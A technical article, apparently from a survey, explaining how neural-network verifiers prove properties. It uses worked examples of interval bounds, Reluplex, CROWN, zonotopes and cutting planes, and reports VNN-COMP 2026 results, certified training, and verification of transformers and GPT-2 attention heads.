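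By contrast, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 46 of the 50 comparisons and refuted the other 4. PyRAT, the runner-up on this set, proved 40 and left 10 open. Such proofs can help carry over results after an engineer has retrained a network or rounded its weights. Suppose that throughout a region the old network's chosen advisory beats every other by more than 2δ, and that each of the new network's scores is within δ of the old network's. Then the new network chooses the same advisory throughout the region, so a proof about the old network's advisories there also holds for the new one. Proving a comparison does not show that either network is safe, because both may make the same mistake.

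### Is specification the harder half?

Faster computers and better algorithms help with checking a property, but not with deciding which property to check. Seshia and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that labelled examples are often the only specification a learned component has. Examples show what the network should do in the cases someone collected, whereas a proof needs a statement about all cases. Cordeiro and colleagues add that the set X is hard to define, as well as Y. X should cover the inputs the network will receive in operation, and for most applications nobody has a precise mathematical definition of them. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example, which leaves out the inputs between the regions.

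A set of language tests in the competition shows how far such a substitute can be from the real requirement. Its networks sort sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, converted each into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around the results. The network has to give the same answer everywhere in the box. The two best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and refuting 662. But a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply, so it is still unclear how the networks would treat real sentences.

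Safety properties are much easier to state for collision avoidance. The inputs are distances, angles and speeds, the forbidden event has an exact definition, and the equations of motion connect the two. Julian and colleagues could therefore calculate which advisories were unacceptable in which states, without collecting examples of good and bad ones. They still had to make assumptions about pilots and intruders, and no trained network could be expected to satisfy their first exact property. But they could see why it failed, and they proposed a weaker property that still implies safety for the encounters it covers.

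This advantage comes from the inputs, not the network. If the same aircraft used a camera to find the intruder, X would have to contain every image of an intruder on a collision course, and nobody has a formula for that set.

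## How a verifier proves a property of a network

A verifier has to determine whether a property in the standard form holds for every input in the set X. The limits on X fix the state of many ReLU units in advance. For example, a unit whose input is positive for all of X is always on. The units whose input can be either positive or negative make the problem hard, because n of them leave up to 2ⁿ linear cases to check.

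### Why no verifier is always fast

The problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one quickly, and a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. The best-known example is 3-SAT. It consists of a list of clauses, each offering three options, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause, as in

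(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d).

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show how to turn any such formula into a network with a single hidden layer. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the formula above, it computes

N = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| + |d − ½| − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) − max(0, a + c − b − 1) − max(0, b − c − d).

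Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, because |v − ½| = max(0, v − ½) + max(0, ½ − v), so the network has eleven hidden units. The four absolute values add up to 2 only if every input is 0 or 1. Each of the last three terms subtracts 1 if its clause is false and nothing if it is true. Setting a to 1 and the rest to 0 satisfies all three clauses, so N is 2. Setting a and c to 1 and the rest to 0 makes the middle clause false, so N is 1.

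N therefore reaches 2 exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. A proof that N stays below 2 shows that the formula has no solution, and any counterexample is a solution. The network for a formula with v variables and m clauses needs only 2v + m hidden units, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

Katz and colleagues published the original proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete with Reluplex, but it had gaps. One part of their network was supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1, and Sälzer and Lange found that it accepted every value in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and confirmed the result. Their repair also shows that the difficulty lies in finding which ReLU units are on, because once those are guessed, only a single linear problem remains. If the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, verification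 can be done in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Trained networks seldom resemble hard logic puzzles, and in a small input region most of their units may already be fixed as active or inactive. Still, a proof that no counterexample exists may have to cover a huge number of cases, whereas anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once.

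### One property, three attempts

A network with two hidden units is enough to compare the main methods:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The units are A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, x − 0.5), so f = A − 2B. The property to prove, f ≤ 0.6, is true because f is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. A verifier cannot plot a network with hundreds of inputs, so it has to prove such properties by calculating bounds.

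Interval arithmetic is the cheapest method. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit from the limits of the layer before:

- A lies between 0 and 1.
- The input of B lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so B lies between 0 and 0.5.
- f = A − 2B is therefore at most 1 − 2 · 0 = 1.

This does not prove f ≤ 0.6, because the bound combines the largest A, which occurs at x = 1, with the smallest B, which occurs only where x is 0.5 or less. Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it does not track how units that depend on the same input vary together.

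Linear relaxation keeps part of that connection by enclosing each undecided unit between straight lines. The graph of A bends at zero, and the line from its left end to its right end lies above it, so A ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. B enters f with a minus sign, so an upper bound on f needs a line below B. Any line through the bend with a slope between 0 and 1 will do. With slope 0.25,

B ≥ 0.25 · (x − 0.5) = 0.25x − 0.125,

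f ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − 2 · (0.25x − 0.125) = 0.75.

The x terms cancel, and the bound is better than 1 but still above 0.6.

The third attempt splits the problem on the sign of x, which decides unit A.

- If x ≤ 0, both units are off and f = 0.
- If x ≥ 0, A is exactly x. The input of B now lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the verifier can choose a new slope for the lower line. With slope 0.5, B ≥ 0.5x − 0.25, so f ≤ x − 2 · (0.5x − 0.25) = 0.5.

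The output is below 0.6 in both halves, which proves the property. The verifier needed two cases instead of four because it never had to split B, although B remains undecided when x ≥ 0.

This loop of bounding, splitting and bounding again is called branch and bound. It can also end in a counterexample. If the property had been f ≤ 0.4, running the network at x = 0.5 would have refuted it.

A verifier can split the input range instead of a unit. Interval arithmetic alone proves the property if the verifier cuts the range at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives bounds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 for the four parts. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu networks, which have five. Cutting each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, but doing the same to the 784 pixels of a small image gives 10⁷⁸⁴.

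### Solvers that search for a counterexample

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Earlier tools gave each ReLU to a logic solver as an either-or choice. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that this can lead to a number of simplex calls exponential in the number of ReLUs. Reluplex delays the choice as long as possible. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and corrects them as it goes.

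In the example, Reluplex would look for an x that makes f at least 0.6. A run might begin with every variable at zero. Reluplex then raises the output of A to 0.6 so that f reaches 0.6. The input of A is still 0, so Reluplex changes x to 0.6. That makes the input of B 0.1, so the output of B must also be 0.1, and f drops to 0.4. Each repair breaks another constraint, and after a set number of repairs to the same unit (five in the experiments), Reluplex splits that unit into two cases, one where its input is at most 0 and one where it is at least 0. Here it splits A. If x ≤ 0, A outputs 0 and f cannot be positive. If x ≥ 0, Reluplex splits B too. f equals x up to x = 0.5 and 1 − x beyond that, so it doesn't reach 0.6 in either case. Simplex finds no solution in any of the three cases, which proves the property.

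Often the repairs succeed and no split is needed. The paper's example uses the two-unit network whose output equals its input. The goal is to determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5, and Reluplex finds the input 0.5 by repairs alone.

Reluplex also reduces the search by tightening the limits on its variables as it goes. With these tighter limits, splitting about a tenth of the units in the ACAS Xu networks was often enough to decide all the others. Reluplex also traces contradictions back to their cause, so if one appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, it undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

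Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about ACAS Xu networks, allowing four hours for each. Two leading logic solvers solved none of them, two others solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one. The realistic properties were harder, and proving property 5, the strong right turn, took more than five hours and 58,914 splits. However, no more than 46 splits were active at once, in a network of 300 units.

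Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, appeared in 2019. It keeps the simplex core but first computes bounds layer by layer. It also accepts other piecewise linear functions, such as the maximum of several values, and can divide the input region among many processors. Both tools are complete for such networks and return a concrete counterexample when a property is false. However, simplex is hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor because it works through long sequences of dependent steps.

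Mixed-integer programming makes the same search available to standard optimisation software. The engineer adds a variable d to each undecided unit, with d = 0 for on and d = 1 for off. For unit A, whose input lies between −1 and 1, the constraints are

A − s = x, 0 ≤ A ≤ 1 − d, 0 ≤ s ≤ d.

If d is 0, then s is 0 and A equals x. If d is 1, then A is 0 and x cannot be positive. The solver first allows d to be a fraction, and the largest f it finds is 0.75, at x = 0.5 and d = 0.25, where A is off by 0.25. It then solves d = 0 and d = 1 separately, the same two halves as before, and the largest values of f are 0.5 and 0.

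The method benefits from decades of work on commercial solvers. But the encoding needs finite limits on the input of every undecided unit (here −1 and 1), and loose limits make the starting bound worse. The solver must also solve at least one linear program per case, which becomes slow for large networks. The method remains useful for small networks, and Ladner and colleagues list it among those that the verifier α,β-CROWN uses.

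### Carrying a whole set through the network

Other verifiers start from the set of inputs and calculate a set that contains every possible output. A zonotope is a convenient shape for this. It has a centre and a list of directions, called generators, and it contains every point reached by starting at the centre and adding a multiple of each generator between −1 and 1. In the example, x = e₁, where e₁ lies between −1 and 1. Weighted sums of zonotopes are zonotopes, so the calculation is exact except at the undecided units.

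At an undecided unit, the verifier encloses the ReLU in a band between two parallel lines and adds a new variable for the position within the band. This gives

A = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂,

B = 0.0625 + 0.25e₁ + 0.1875e₃,

f = A − 2B = 0.125 + 0.25e₂ − 0.375e₃.

The largest value is 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.75. Because A and B share e₁, the verifier can cancel it, which interval arithmetic cannot do. But the verifier treats e₂ and e₃ as independent, although both errors depend on x. In a different two-unit example, Athavale and colleagues obtain an output range of 0 to 3, while the true maximum is 2.

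Zonotopes are fast because finding their limits takes only additions. But every undecided unit adds a generator, and the upper and lower lines must be parallel. For B, the lower line must therefore have slope 0.25. That is the best choice here, but a parallel lower line often is not.

A star set also has a centre and directions, but it allows any linear constraints on the multiples, not only limits of −1 and 1. A verifier can therefore cut a set exactly where a unit switches. In the example, cuts at x = 0 and x = 0.5 produce three stars, on which f equals 0, x and 1 − x. Together, their outputs cover exactly the range from 0 to 0.5. The verifiers NNV and nnenum use star sets. Because the method returns the whole set of outputs, it suits questions about what an aircraft does next. However, an exact analysis can double the number of stars at every undecided unit, and finding the limits of a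 star requires solving a linear program. An approximate version avoids the doubling by keeping one star and enclosing each undecided unit in a triangle of linear constraints.

### Linear bounds on a graphics processor

CROWN computes linear bounds without a linear-programming solver. It starts by writing the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. For an upper bound, it replaces each unit with a line above it if its weight is positive, or a line below it if its weight is negative, as in the calculation that gave 0.75. This gives a linear expression in the units of the previous layer. CROWN repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain, then sets each input to the end of its range that makes the expression largest.

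The lines depend on the limits of each unit's input, so CROWN first calculates those limits with a similar backward pass for each hidden layer. The time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. But each pass consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that this method is a few orders of magnitude faster than a linear-programming solver.

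The weak point is the choice of slopes for the lower lines. Writing α for the slope at B, the bound in the example becomes

f ≤ (0.5 − 2α) · x + 0.5 + α,

and its maximum for x between −1 and 1 is the larger of 1 − α and 3α. CROWN chooses the slope that keeps the line close to the ReLU. For B, whose input is mostly negative, that is 0, and the bound is 1, no better than interval arithmetic. A slope of 1 would give 3.

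The extension α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient steps, much as one trains a network, so it needs several passes instead of one. Here it would move towards α = 0.25 and a bound of 0.75. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without risking a false proof.

Splitting creates another problem, because CROWN on its own ignores the condition that defines a case. Suppose A is off and B is on. No input fits this case, since x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. But CROWN uses only the fact that x lies between −1 and 1. With A = 0 and B = x − 0.5, it computes f = 1 − 2x, which reaches 3 at x = −1. Both units are already fixed, so the verifier cannot split further and the case remains unresolved.

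Wang and colleagues solve this with multipliers, called β, which give their method the name β-CROWN. In the case in question, −x and x − 0.5 are both zero or positive, so adding positive multiples of them cannot make the right-hand side too small:

f ≤ 1 − 2x + β₁ · (−x) + β₂ · (x − 0.5).

Setting β₂ = β₁ + 2 cancels x and leaves a bound of −0.5β₁. No real output can stay below a bound that falls without limit as β₁ grows, so no input satisfies this case's conditions. In a network this small, the verifier could shorten the range of x instead, but in a larger one, the condition that a hidden unit is on usually cuts diagonally across the input box, so the remaining region is not a box.

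With the multipliers, branch and bound is complete without a linear-programming solver, and a graphics processor can work on many cases at once. Each bound can be weaker than a solver's, but the extra speed more than compensates. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three image classifiers, with a limit of one hour per property. On one of them, an older method that solves a linear program for each case took 2,368 seconds on average, examined about 1,000 cases and left 36 per cent of the properties undecided. β-CROWN, with the same rule for choosing which unit to split, took 226 seconds, examined about 510,000 cases and left 6 per cent undecided. It examined roughly 5,000 times as many cases per second, though the two methods ran on different hardware.

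A better rule for choosing the unit reduced the average to 118 seconds and about 208,000 cases. It computes a quick bound for each of a few promising units before choosing one.

Recalculating the limits of hidden units after a split also helps. Suppose the verifier had split B instead of A in the example. When x ≤ 0.5, B is off and f equals A. With the old limits of −1 and 1, the line above A still reaches 0.75 at x = 0.5. With the new limits of −1 and 0.5, the line becomes (x + 1)/3, which reaches only 0.5 there and completes the proof. β-CROWN can improve these limits together with the final bound, whereas a linear program treats them as fixed.

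These parts make up α,β-CROWN. Ten of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition ran on machines with a graphics processor. However, faster hardware does not remove the exponential growth. If each further unit doubles the number of cases, a machine a thousand times faster can split only about ten more units in the same time.

### The limit on treating units one at a time

Without splitting, the best bound in the example was 0.75, whatever the slope. The tightest linear constraints on a single undecided unit form a triangle: the output is at least zero, at least the input, and no higher than the upper line. At x = 0.5, the triangle for A allows A = 0.75 and the triangle for B allows B = 0, so A − 2B can be 0.75. A method that encloses A and B separately in this way cannot exclude that combination.

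Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this limit applies to a family of verifiers that includes CROWN and those based on zonotopes. They also proved that methods which start from the dual problem, the standard reformulation of an optimisation problem in terms of multipliers, have the same limit. To test how much the limit matters in practice, they used more than 22 years of processor time to calculate the best possible bound of this type for networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs.

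One of the digit networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, and its training included deliberately altered images. Salman and colleagues tried to find the share of test images that the network gets wrong, or can be made to get wrong by changing each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixed-integer programming, with an hour per problem, showed that the share was between 16 and 34 per cent. A fast relaxation showed only that it was at most 71 per cent, and the best possible relaxation lowered this bound to 62 per cent. Most of the gap therefore came from the triangles, not from a poor choice of lines within them. For a network of the same size whose training had rewarded good linear bounds, the true share was 14.45 per cent and the best relaxation gave a bound of 17.24 per cent. The limit is thus much less of a problem for networks trained with verification in mind.

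A cutting plane gets past the limit by relating several units to each other. In the example, every x between −1 and 1 satisfies

3A ≤ x + 1 + 2B.

For x ≤ 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is not negative. Between 0 and 0.5, the inequality is 3x ≤ x + 1, which holds because x is at most 0.5. Beyond that, both sides equal 3x. But the inequality excludes the troublesome combination x = 0.5, A = 0.75, B = 0, which would require 2.25 ≤ 1.5. With this inequality added to the two triangles, the largest possible f is 0.5, which proves the property without any split.

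Useful cutting planes are hard to find among the vast number of possible ones, and each one adds to the computation needed for a bound. α,β-CROWN includes two methods that address this. GCP-CROWN adds general cutting planes to the bound through multipliers, in the same way as split constraints. BICCOS derives cutting planes from the search. Once the verifier has proved that some combination of on and off units contains no counterexample, BICCOS adds an inequality that rules out that combination in the remaining cases.

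*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents another way around this limit, which still treats each unit separately but uses its individual inputs. For example, a unit might compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangle depends only on the sum, so at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 it allows an output of up to 1, although the true output is 0. The inequality "output ≤ x₂ + 1" always holds and gives exactly 0 at that point. This method would not have helped in the example with A and B, because each of those units has only one input, so the triangle is already as tight as possible.

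Semidefinite programming, a more powerful and much slower kind of optimisation, can account for interactions between all the units in a layer. Wang and colleagues report that one such verifier took two to three hours on a graphics processor to check a single property, while β-CROWN with splitting proved more images robust in about a thousandth of the time.

They also compared methods on a digit-recognition network with five layers of 100 units. CROWN alone proved 16 per cent of 1,000 test images robust, in under a second each. PRIMA, which relaxes groups of units jointly, proved 51 per cent. β-CROWN with splitting, using mixed-integer programming to bound the hidden units, proved 70 per cent in 102 seconds each, less time than PRIMA needed. No verifier could have proved more than 84 per cent, because attacks succeeded on some of the remaining images.

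### Smooth functions and attention

All these methods rely on a ReLU being exactly linear once it is known to be on or off. Many networks instead use smooth functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. A verifier can enclose these between straight lines too, but splitting never makes them linear. For example, over an interval of width w, the line joining the ends of the curve y = x² lies up to w²/4 above it. Halving the interval divides the gap by four, but no number of halvings reduces it to zero. Splitting can still prove a property that holds with some margin, but the verifier may keep splitting forever on one that only just holds. α,β-CROWN uses a method called GenBaB to split smooth functions.

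Transformers, the networks behind current language models, complicate verification further because their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. The layers then apply softmax, which involves exponentials and a division. For a sentence of 10 words, each represented by 64 numbers, a single attention calculation involves 10 · 10 · 64 = 6,400 such products before the softmax.

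Take one product q · k, with q and k both between −1 and 1. Two planes lie above it:

q · k ≤ 1 + q − k and q · k ≤ 1 − q + k.

Both bounds are valid because (1 + q)(1 − k) and (1 − q)(1 + k) cannot be negative. At q = 1 and k = −1, where the product is −1, the left-hand bound gives 3 and the right-hand bound gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the left-hand bound gives exactly −1 and the right-hand bound gives 3. The earlier method for transformers always uses the left-hand bound, even where it is much looser than the right-hand one.

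Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the planes. The smaller of the two bounds is

1 + q − k − max(0, 2q − 2k),

which contains a ReLU. A verifier can therefore replace it with a line of adjustable slope, exactly as for unit B. A slope of 0 gives the left-hand plane, a slope of 1 gives the right-hand one, and slopes in between give mixtures. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,400 robustness questions about ten transformers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and obtained tighter results on most of them, at the cost of more computing time. The method is still incomplete: even the smaller of the two bounds is 1 at q = k = 0, where the true product is 0, and errors of this kind add up over thousands of products and several layers.

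## How far robustness proofs scale

Developers often test their verifiers on networks of their own choosing, so published results are hard to compare. The annual competition VNN-COMP gives every tool the same questions. Thirteen tools took part in July 2026, and Ladner and colleagues report the results. Eight teams took part the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

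Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each team chooses one of three machine types, of which one has 64 processor cores and the other two have fewer cores and a graphics processor. Whoever proposes a set of questions chooses the time limits, which normally add up to no more than six hours per set. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

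The main track had 24 sets with 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This total depends heavily on the mix of questions, so the results for individual sets are more informative. Almost a third of the questions come from the sentence-sorting tests, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants).

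### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck (written with an AI coding agent) each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and refuted it in 47. Ladner and colleagues report that running times in the original 2017 experiments ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. Reluplex needed more than five hours for property 5 alone. PyRAT took at most 10.3 seconds on any of the six questions about properties 5 to 10, which come last in the 2026 list of running times. Judging by their place in that list, 39 of the 47 refutations concern property 2, whose counterexamples are nuisance alerts.

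Faster hardware explains only part of the change. The tool nnenum uses no graphics processor, and it also proved all 139 true properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled 92 of the 186 questions by first searching for a counterexample and then calculating linear bounds without splitting. So about half of the ACAS Xu questions are easy for modern bounding methods, and the rest need branch and bound.

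Developers have known these questions for nine years and can tune their tools to them, but NeuralSAT, which its developers run without tuning, also proved all 139.

For collision avoidance, the gain in speed matters most when a safety argument needs many proofs. Checking the closed-loop property for VerticalCAS involved 42,032 queries about networks slightly smaller than those of ACAS Xu. If each query took two seconds, one machine could finish them in about 23 hours. For networks of this size, computing time is no longer the main obstacle to checking an open-loop property.

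### Larger networks

The competition also includes much larger networks, most of them image classifiers. The table shows how many questions α,β-CROWN settled in six of the sets.

| Set | Parameters | Input values that can vary | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
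| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

CIFAR-100 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 categories, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs in 200 categories. Each question is whether small changes to one image can change the network's classification, with a limit of 100 seconds. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 images robust, showed that 33 were not and left 40 open, so it settled 80 per cent. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck did slightly better than α,β-CROWN and settled 178 questions, or 89 per cent.

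These percentages are not certified accuracies, because the designers removed every image that the basic CROWN method could prove robust. SuperSimple therefore proved nothing in either set, and the leading tools would settle a larger share of randomly chosen images. The designers kept some images with known counterexamples (around 18 per cent in CIFAR-100) to catch unsound tools.

VGG-16, a classifier for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, has 138 million parameters, which makes it by far the largest network in the table. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes, but some of the properties allow very little to change. They range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and the description of the set does not include the size of the changes. If only one value can vary, the network is a function of one variable, however many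 weights it has.

### What makes a network hard to verify

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest lattice networks, yet α,β-CROWN could not resolve 77 of the 200 questions about them. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so splitting the input range works well. Most of their weights are also zero.

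For a ReLU network, the number of undecided units matters more, and it depends on the perturbation radius. The two units in the previous section's network, f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 0.5), switch at 0 and 0.5. Around the input 0.4, neither unit is undecided if the radius is below 0.1, and the proof takes one linear calculation. One unit is undecided if the radius is between 0.1 and 0.4, and both are if it is above 0.4. In a large image classifier, a small increase in the radius can add thousands of undecided units.

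The same function can also be easy or hard to verify depending on how someone writes it down. Suppose a unit's output z always lies between 0 and 1. Then

z = 0.5 + max(0, z − 0.5) − max(0, 0.5 − z),

and the right-hand side contains two undecided units where there were none. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites networks on this principle, so that they compute exactly the same outputs but are harder to verify. One competition set contains 120 questions about original and rewritten networks, some of them from ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them, PyRAT 94 and another branch-and-bound tool, Bright, 82.

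Memory also limits how far these proofs scale. To bound a unit, CROWN needs one coefficient for each input value. For a layer of 100,000 units and the 150,528 inputs of VGG-16, that is 15 billion coefficients, which take up 60 gigabytes. The largest graphics processor in the competition has 24 gigabytes. A verifier can process such a layer in parts, but that takes longer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, consider this memory the practical limit on verification. They adapted α,β-CROWN to spread its matrices over several processors, using techniques from the training of large AI models.

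### Training a network so that it can be verified

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on each training image. Adversarial training first searches for a small change to the image that increases the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. This makes the network harder to attack, but a verifier may still be unable to prove it robust. Certified training calculates an upper limit on the error over all images within the chosen radius and adjusts the weights to lower that limit. This calculation must be fast because training repeats it millions of times, so certified training usually uses interval arithmetic.

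The two-unit network f shows why this reduces accuracy. For inputs between −1 and 1, its true maximum is 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1. The simpler network h(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x) has the same maximum, and interval arithmetic finds it exactly, so training that rewards low interval bounds favours h. But h keeps rising until x = 1, whereas f peaks at 0.5 and falls back to zero, so h cannot do a task that needs the peak.

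For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted mixture of the adversarial error and the interval bound. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 is an image dataset similar to CIFAR-100 but with only ten categories.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
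|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Networks with ordinary training classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks trained to be provably robust at a radius of 2/255 have a standard accuracy roughly ten percentage points lower or more, and at 8/255 the drop is more than thirty points. At the larger radius, the network is both correct and provably robust on only about one image in three. The TinyImageNet figures are even lower, but with 200 categories, random guessing would be right only once in 200 times.

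Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. At 2/255, the wide network has higher standard accuracy and lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but the verifier also timed out on more than twice as many of its images. If every timed-out image were correctly classified and robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the normal one 72.6, so the table doesn't show which is more robust. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 images, which took about 35 days of computing.

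Kaulen chose 60 of these questions for the competition. Eighteen had timed out, and another 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, or 63 per cent, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 33 and NeuralSAT 20. As with CIFAR-100, the percentage reflects a deliberately difficult selection.

All these radii are small. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets each value rise or fall by two steps, which a person would hardly notice. Even 8/255 is about 3 per cent of the full range. A shadow across the scene, or a shift of the picture by one pixel, can change many values by dozens of steps, and the proof then no longer applies.

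Even so, such a proof at a radius of 2/255 covers about 10²¹⁴⁷ different CIFAR-10 images, because each of the 3,072 values in an image has five possible settings.

### Transformers

Even very small transformers are hard to verify because their attention layers multiply computed values together. The competition's two vision transformers have only two and three layers. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity calculated from the input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training. Both networks classify only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

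The questions use a radius of 1/255, which is half the smaller radius used for the certified CIFAR-10 networks. The designers removed images that a basic method could prove robust and images on which an attack succeeded. α,β-CROWN proved that 123 of the remaining 200 images were robust, within 100 seconds each.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the organisers usually do not know the right answer, and they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Since the designers had removed the images with known counterexamples, a mistaken proof would probably go unnoticed in this set. ACT gave wrong answers in two other sets, so α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer measure of what verifiers can do.

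Researchers have verified somewhat larger transformers that process text. These models represent each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a perturbation changes those numbers slightly. The ten review classifiers of Liu and colleagues have up to six layers and include versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Each verification problem perturbs the embedding of one word in a review and keeps the others fixed. A proof means that the classifier's judgement of that review stays the same for every embedding within a given radius of the original. It covers replacing the word with a synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies within that radius.

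On some questions about six-layer models, Liu and colleagues could prove a largest radius up to 3.6 times that of the earlier method. The advantage grew with the number of layers, because each layer adds products whose bounds their method can tighten. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues also propose adjustable linear bounds for these products. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

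Robustness is also harder to prove for longer texts. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and update an internal state at each step, so errors in the bounds can build up. If a verifier overestimates the range of the state by 1 per cent at each step, the error grows by a factor of more than 26,000 over 1,024 steps. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests this by perturbing one word at different distances from the end of a text. In a first run on 50 documents, interval arithmetic failed on two common types of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM. Zonotopes also became much weaker. When the perturbed word was 1,024 places back, the provable radius was less than a tenth of that for the last word in every GRU document and in 76 per cent of the LSTM documents.

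However, interval arithmetic still worked on two models with a simpler rule for updating the state, so the architecture can matter more than the verifier.

### Language models

The available results for models that generate text concern much narrower properties. Verifiers that scale to large networks are usually incomplete, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out, so a property may still hold when they fail to prove it. Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal by the developers of NeuralSAT for representing sets of values inside large GPT models.

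The largest model with detailed results is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose small version has 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied its attention heads, which set how much weight each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text so far receives. They mainly asked whether a head gives the most weight to the same token for every small perturbation of the embeddings. This is a property of one component and does not constrain what the model writes.

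Their method uses the fact that an attention head's weights always add up to 1. Suppose the bounds are 0.5 to 0.7 for the first token, 0.3 to 0.5 for the second and 0.2 to 0.4 for the third. The three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token has the largest weight. Without the sum constraint, the bounds would also allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5.

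In the first layer of GPT-2, with a radius of 0.001, Zhang and colleagues certified 70.2 per cent of cases. Their search for counterexamples showed that no method could have certified more than 72.7 per cent. In the second layer, they certified 47.9 per cent against an upper limit of 78.1 per cent, for inputs of only eight tokens. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1 per cent against an upper limit of 90.9 per cent, with a radius of 0.0005, and each input took about 45 minutes.

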